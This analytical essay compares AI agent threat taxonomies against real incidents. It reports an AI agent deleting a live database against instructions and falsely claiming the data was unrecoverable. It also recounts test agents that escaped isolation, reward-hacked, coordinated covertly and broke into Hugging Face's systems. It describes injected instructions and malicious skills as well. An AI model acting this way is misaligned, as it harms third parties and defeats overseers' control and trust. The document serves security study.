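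In the Amazon Q case, someone inserted an instruction into an update of Amazon's programming assistant, telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon reported that the instruction had failed to run. OWASP classes the case as tool misuse because the assistant would have done the damage with legitimate tools. The case fits the supply chain category equally well, and that category suggests a different remedy, checking more carefully who can change the product's code. If a company had only restricted the assistant's tools, another attacker could still have inserted an instruction the same way.

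Replit's agent, which writes and runs software for its users, deleted a live database after a user had told it to make no more changes. It then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Claw Times lists a similar case from early 2026, in which an OpenClaw agent emptied a user's inbox. "Rogue" seems a strong word for either agent, and OWASP's older heading, "excessive agency", points more directly to the remedy of removing the permission to delete.

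The Mexican case fits worst. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and exploit writing. According to Claw Times, OWASP matched the breach to excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and tool misuse. But the remedy for excessive agency and tool misuse is for developers to limit what an agent can do, and the Mexican agencies had no control over the attackers' AI tools. Counting this breach as a success for the agent list would mean counting almost any crime in which the criminal used an agent.

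The best match between a predicted threat and an incident involves skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Skills are written instructions, sometimes accompanied by programs, that extend what the agent can do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) notes that marketplaces offer more than a million of them. It cites the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026, three months after OpenClaw's release. OWASP had included compromised plugins and prompts in its supply chain class two months before VirusTotal documented these skills. The class was specific enough to act on, since it gave readers a reason to ask who wrote a skill before installing it. The threat was not difficult to predict, because criminals had been publishing malicious JavaScript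 packages for years.

Flowise is a program for building agents. Attackers could send it a configuration for a new tool, and the program ran part of that configuration as code. OWASP's class for unexpected code execution loosely covers this, but the attack did not require deceiving an agent. The flaw is ordinary code injection, which was on MITRE's 2009 Top 25 list.

Older lists thus had a reasonable class for five of the six incidents. OWASP's list for language models covers Amazon Q, Replit and the malicious skills, CWE covers Flowise, and ATT&CK covers the individual steps of the Mexican breach. Pirch and colleagues go back further and compare agents with operating systems. All four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted text into the same working memory. They also enforced limits on file access with the same privileges they used to process input, so an attacker who subverted one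 might well subvert the other. Researchers who wrote the 1970s reports on operating systems would have recognised both mistakes.

### The Hugging Face breach

Only the sixth incident needed a class missing from the older lists. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models or datasets. The company did not know which model the agents used. It compared the breach to the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been predicting.

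Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents behind the breach were its own. Before then, anyone classifying the breach would probably have grouped it with the Mexican one, as the work of criminals using an AI tool. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck escaped the isolated environment and, with no human directing them, broke into other organisations' systems to look for solutions. At least one agent described the access as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, but the intrusion continued.

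OpenAI's announcement did not change the evidence on Hugging Face's servers, so a victim may be unable to tell whether an agent has a human attacker behind it. Classifying an incident under a taxonomy that depends on this distinction will sometimes require information that only the agent's operator has.

OWASP's class of rogue agents does fit the breach. Sotiropoulos and colleagues published it seven months earlier, describing it as misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. OWASP's February guide had an earlier version of the class, misaligned and deceptive behaviour. OWASP deserves credit for including the possibility when there was little evidence beyond laboratory studies and the Replit case.

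The class is less useful as a guide to what to do. It puts an agent that wrecked its own user's database together with agents that worked for days to get around their restrictions and harmed a third party. Backups and tighter permissions deal with the first problem. OpenAI's response to the second includes more isolated test environments, less internet access and more monitoring of the models' reasoning. OpenAI also identified four patterns behind the breach:

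- reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend
- persistence with tasks that seem impossible
- communication between agents that were supposed to work separately
- agents taking over goals from one another

These patterns would make more specific classes than "rogue agents", since a developer could test for each. OWASP's class on communication between agents doesn't cover the third pattern well because it focuses on forged messages, and OpenAI's agents should not have been exchanging messages at all.

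The class was of almost no use to Hugging Face, because the company did not run the agents. It needed the same defences it would need against a human intruder. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

### One attack in two taxonomies

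Researchers proposed further taxonomies in 2026, and two of them divide the same attack quite differently. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious document and follows an instruction hidden in it. The instruction stays in the agent's memory and eventually leads to an action that nobody authorised.

Baek and colleagues describe a threat *T* by four sets of labels:

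*T* = ⟨*S*, *B*, *P*, *A*⟩

*S* is the set of system parts the attack affects, *B* the boundaries it crosses, *P* the security properties it violates, and *A* the kinds of agent system in which researchers have tried it. Each set can contain several labels, so an analyst can list the document, the memory and the final action for the same attack.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) divides attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) into 7 categories containing 23 kinds of attack. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The paper cites a study of more than 177,000 MCP tools, which found that the share able to change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% by February 2026. The table applies both sets of definitions to the malicious document.

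| Step | Baek and colleagues | Acharya and Gupta |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the document | Boundary: between agent and environment | Resource injection or prompt injection via a tool |
| It follows the instruction | Affected part: reasoning and planning | The same entry |
| The instruction stays in memory | Affected part: memory and knowledge. Property: integrity of stored information | Memory poisoning |
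| The agent takes an unauthorised action | Affected part: action and tools. Property: integrity of actions and permissions | Capability chaining, if the action combines tools that are harmless separately |

As in OWASP's incident record, the counts would depend on the labels. Under the scheme of Baek and colleagues, each attack of this type stays one record with several labels. Under the other scheme, the same attack could become three entries in two categories, or one entry under the step the investigators considered most important.

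The hierarchy has advantages for an engineer. For example, it illustrates capability chaining with a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email, which are each harmless alone but together can send private files to a stranger. "Integrity of actions and permissions" gives an engineer much less idea of what to look for.

The four sets of labels also don't record the order of events, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker might poison the memory first and wait for the agent to use it, or fool the agent first and have it write to its own memory. Both attacks could get the same labels, but a defender has to protect the memory from outsiders to stop the first and from the agent to stop the second.

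The two taxonomies differ more on the Hugging Face breach. Acharya and Gupta assign each of their 23 attacks to a malicious developer, an external attacker or a malicious server, so they have no entry for an agent that acts on its own. Baek and colleagues include reward hacking, one of the four patterns that OpenAI identified. They exclude general alignment failures unless an attacker causes them or the behaviour amounts to a security failure. The breach meets the second condition because it involved breaking into another company's systems.

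Baek and colleagues also examined which threats researchers have tested, selecting 22 studies that had published code, data or other materials. Most of the attacks targeted the reasoning, memory or tools of a single agent. Few involved complicated groups of agents or harm that develops over a long time. The selection may not represent the whole field, but the gap matters because the Hugging Face breach involved many agents over several days.

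Acharya and Gupta also used their taxonomy to score defences. No existing defence covered more than 34% of the attacks, and their own design covered 91% in theory. As with ATT&CK coverage, a defence can count as covering an attack without stopping every version of it, and the same people wrote the list of attacks and designed the highest-scoring defence.

### A comparison of 16 frameworks

Although incidents are scarce, researchers have scored the agent threat lists. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gave each of 16 frameworks one of three scores on each of 193 threats to systems of several agents. OWASP's agent guidance had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Mean scores were lowest for non-determinism (an agent may act differently each time it gets the same task), at 1.231, and data leakage, at 1.340.

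According to the study's summary, no framework achieves "majority coverage of any single category", which seems to contradict the 65.3%. If 65.3% were the share of threats that OWASP covers, OWASP would have to cover a majority of the threats in at least one category, because an overall share can't be higher than the share in every category.

The likeliest explanation is that the scores run from 1 to 3 and that the percentage is the mean score divided by 3. OWASP's mean would then be about 1.96, just under the 2 that Nguyen and colleagues set as the minimum they expected. On such a scale, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. Measured from the bottom of the scale, OWASP's coverage is:

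(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.48

This is slightly less than half, so the two claims are barely compatible. For both to be true, OWASP must have scored almost the same in all nine categories. If it had scored 1.6 in a category of average size, its average in the other eight would have been just over 2, and it would have scored above half in at least one of them.

The list of threats is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. An AI model generated about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of agent systems, and one professional with a certificate from NVIDIA did the first review. Nguyen and colleagues then organised the results into the 193 items, some of which overlap. For instance, two items describe on-screen suggestions that run tools without the user seeing, so a framework that ignores this problem loses points twice.

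The model's instructions also affected the result. They required the model to explain why each threat differed from those already known for single models, so that the list would not repeat what NIST's publications cover. This makes sense for a study of new threats, but it puts NIST's documents at a disadvantage in the comparison.

Many of the threats are plausible. In one, an approval request takes effect automatically if nobody answers within two hours, so an attacker sends it on a Friday and it goes through before anyone reviews it on Monday. But the scores give a threat that nobody has tried as much weight as one that attackers use every week. A high score means that a framework discusses many of the threats on this list, which is not evidence that organisations using the framework suffer fewer attacks.

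Nguyen and colleagues have begun to sort the threats they list into those that attackers have used, those that someone has demonstrated and those that remain theoretical. Scoring the frameworks only on threats that attackers have used would be a much better test, though there may be few of them.

### What an agent incident report needs

Attackers may have had little reason to use elaborate attacks on agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) points out that phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software are usually cheaper and more reliable. The paper combines the views of 23 experts on how organisations should report attacks on agents. It also gives several reasons why attacks that do happen may leave little trace in the public record.

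There is no standard for reporting attacks on AI agents. Ordinary security reports are designed for cases where an attacker exploits a flaw in a system and harms whoever runs it. An agent incident may involve no flaw in any single part and instead result from how several parts interact while the agent is working. The text that misled the agent may disappear once that work ends. It can also be unclear whether an event was an attack, for example when an agent carries out a dangerous instruction from a user authorized to give it.

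The law fills few of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but a weakness like EchoLeak that lets an attacker take control of an agent falls outside this duty unless serious harm follows. The EU has also postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that the logs include tool use, changes to memory or tasks passed between agents. Six months may be too short if an attacker poisons an agent's memory gradually.

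Pustozerova and colleagues propose a list of what a report should contain. Its main elements correspond to questions that the incidents above raised:

| Element | What to record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's steps | Messages, reasoning, data read and written, and the source of all outside data | Did someone plant an instruction? |
| Autonomy | What the designers let the agent do alone, and what it actually did alone | Did the agent exceed its limits, or were the limits too loose? |
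| Tools and identity | The tools available, the exact use of each, and whose permissions applied | Whose authority did the agent misuse? |
| Delegation | The person or agent that started the task, and everyone who passed it on | Where did the harmful request begin? |
| Other agents | The agents that were supposed to take part, those that did, and their messages | Did one agent fail, or did the failure come from several working together? |

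Such a report would explain how the attack worked, which some existing incident records do not. If an email assistant sent a customer's invoice to a stranger, an investigator could trace the data it had just read to an email from the stranger, and see from its permissions that it could send any file to anyone.

The OpenAI agents reached the internet and other companies' systems, although their developers had meant to isolate them. The distinction between permitted and actual autonomy would have captured this, the most important fact about the agents. Pustozerova and colleagues designed their scheme for attacks on agents, but they suggest that investigators could also use it when an agent causes the incident, and mention the OpenAI case as an example.

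Full records are expensive to keep and analyse. Hugging Face used AI to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days. A small company might not have managed this, and its incident might have been recorded as an unexplained loss of data.

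Detailed reports can also expose personal data and trade secrets, and an attacker might cause an incident just to force a competitor to disclose them. An agent under an attacker's control might falsify its logs. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend records that reveal tampering, and public reports that use broad categories instead of free text. Categories that are too broad would repeat the earlier problem of classes that fit everything, while very narrow ones could identify the victim.

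Companies will also report little if they expect punishment. The expert on the US electric grid made this point about rules that fine power companies for weaknesses they report themselves. European aviation is a better model. Airlines and crews must report some events and can report others voluntarily, and the rules require names to be removed and protect the people who report. Such a scheme can also collect near misses, which a duty to report only harmful incidents leaves out. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not yet understand what it meant, and the tests resumed.
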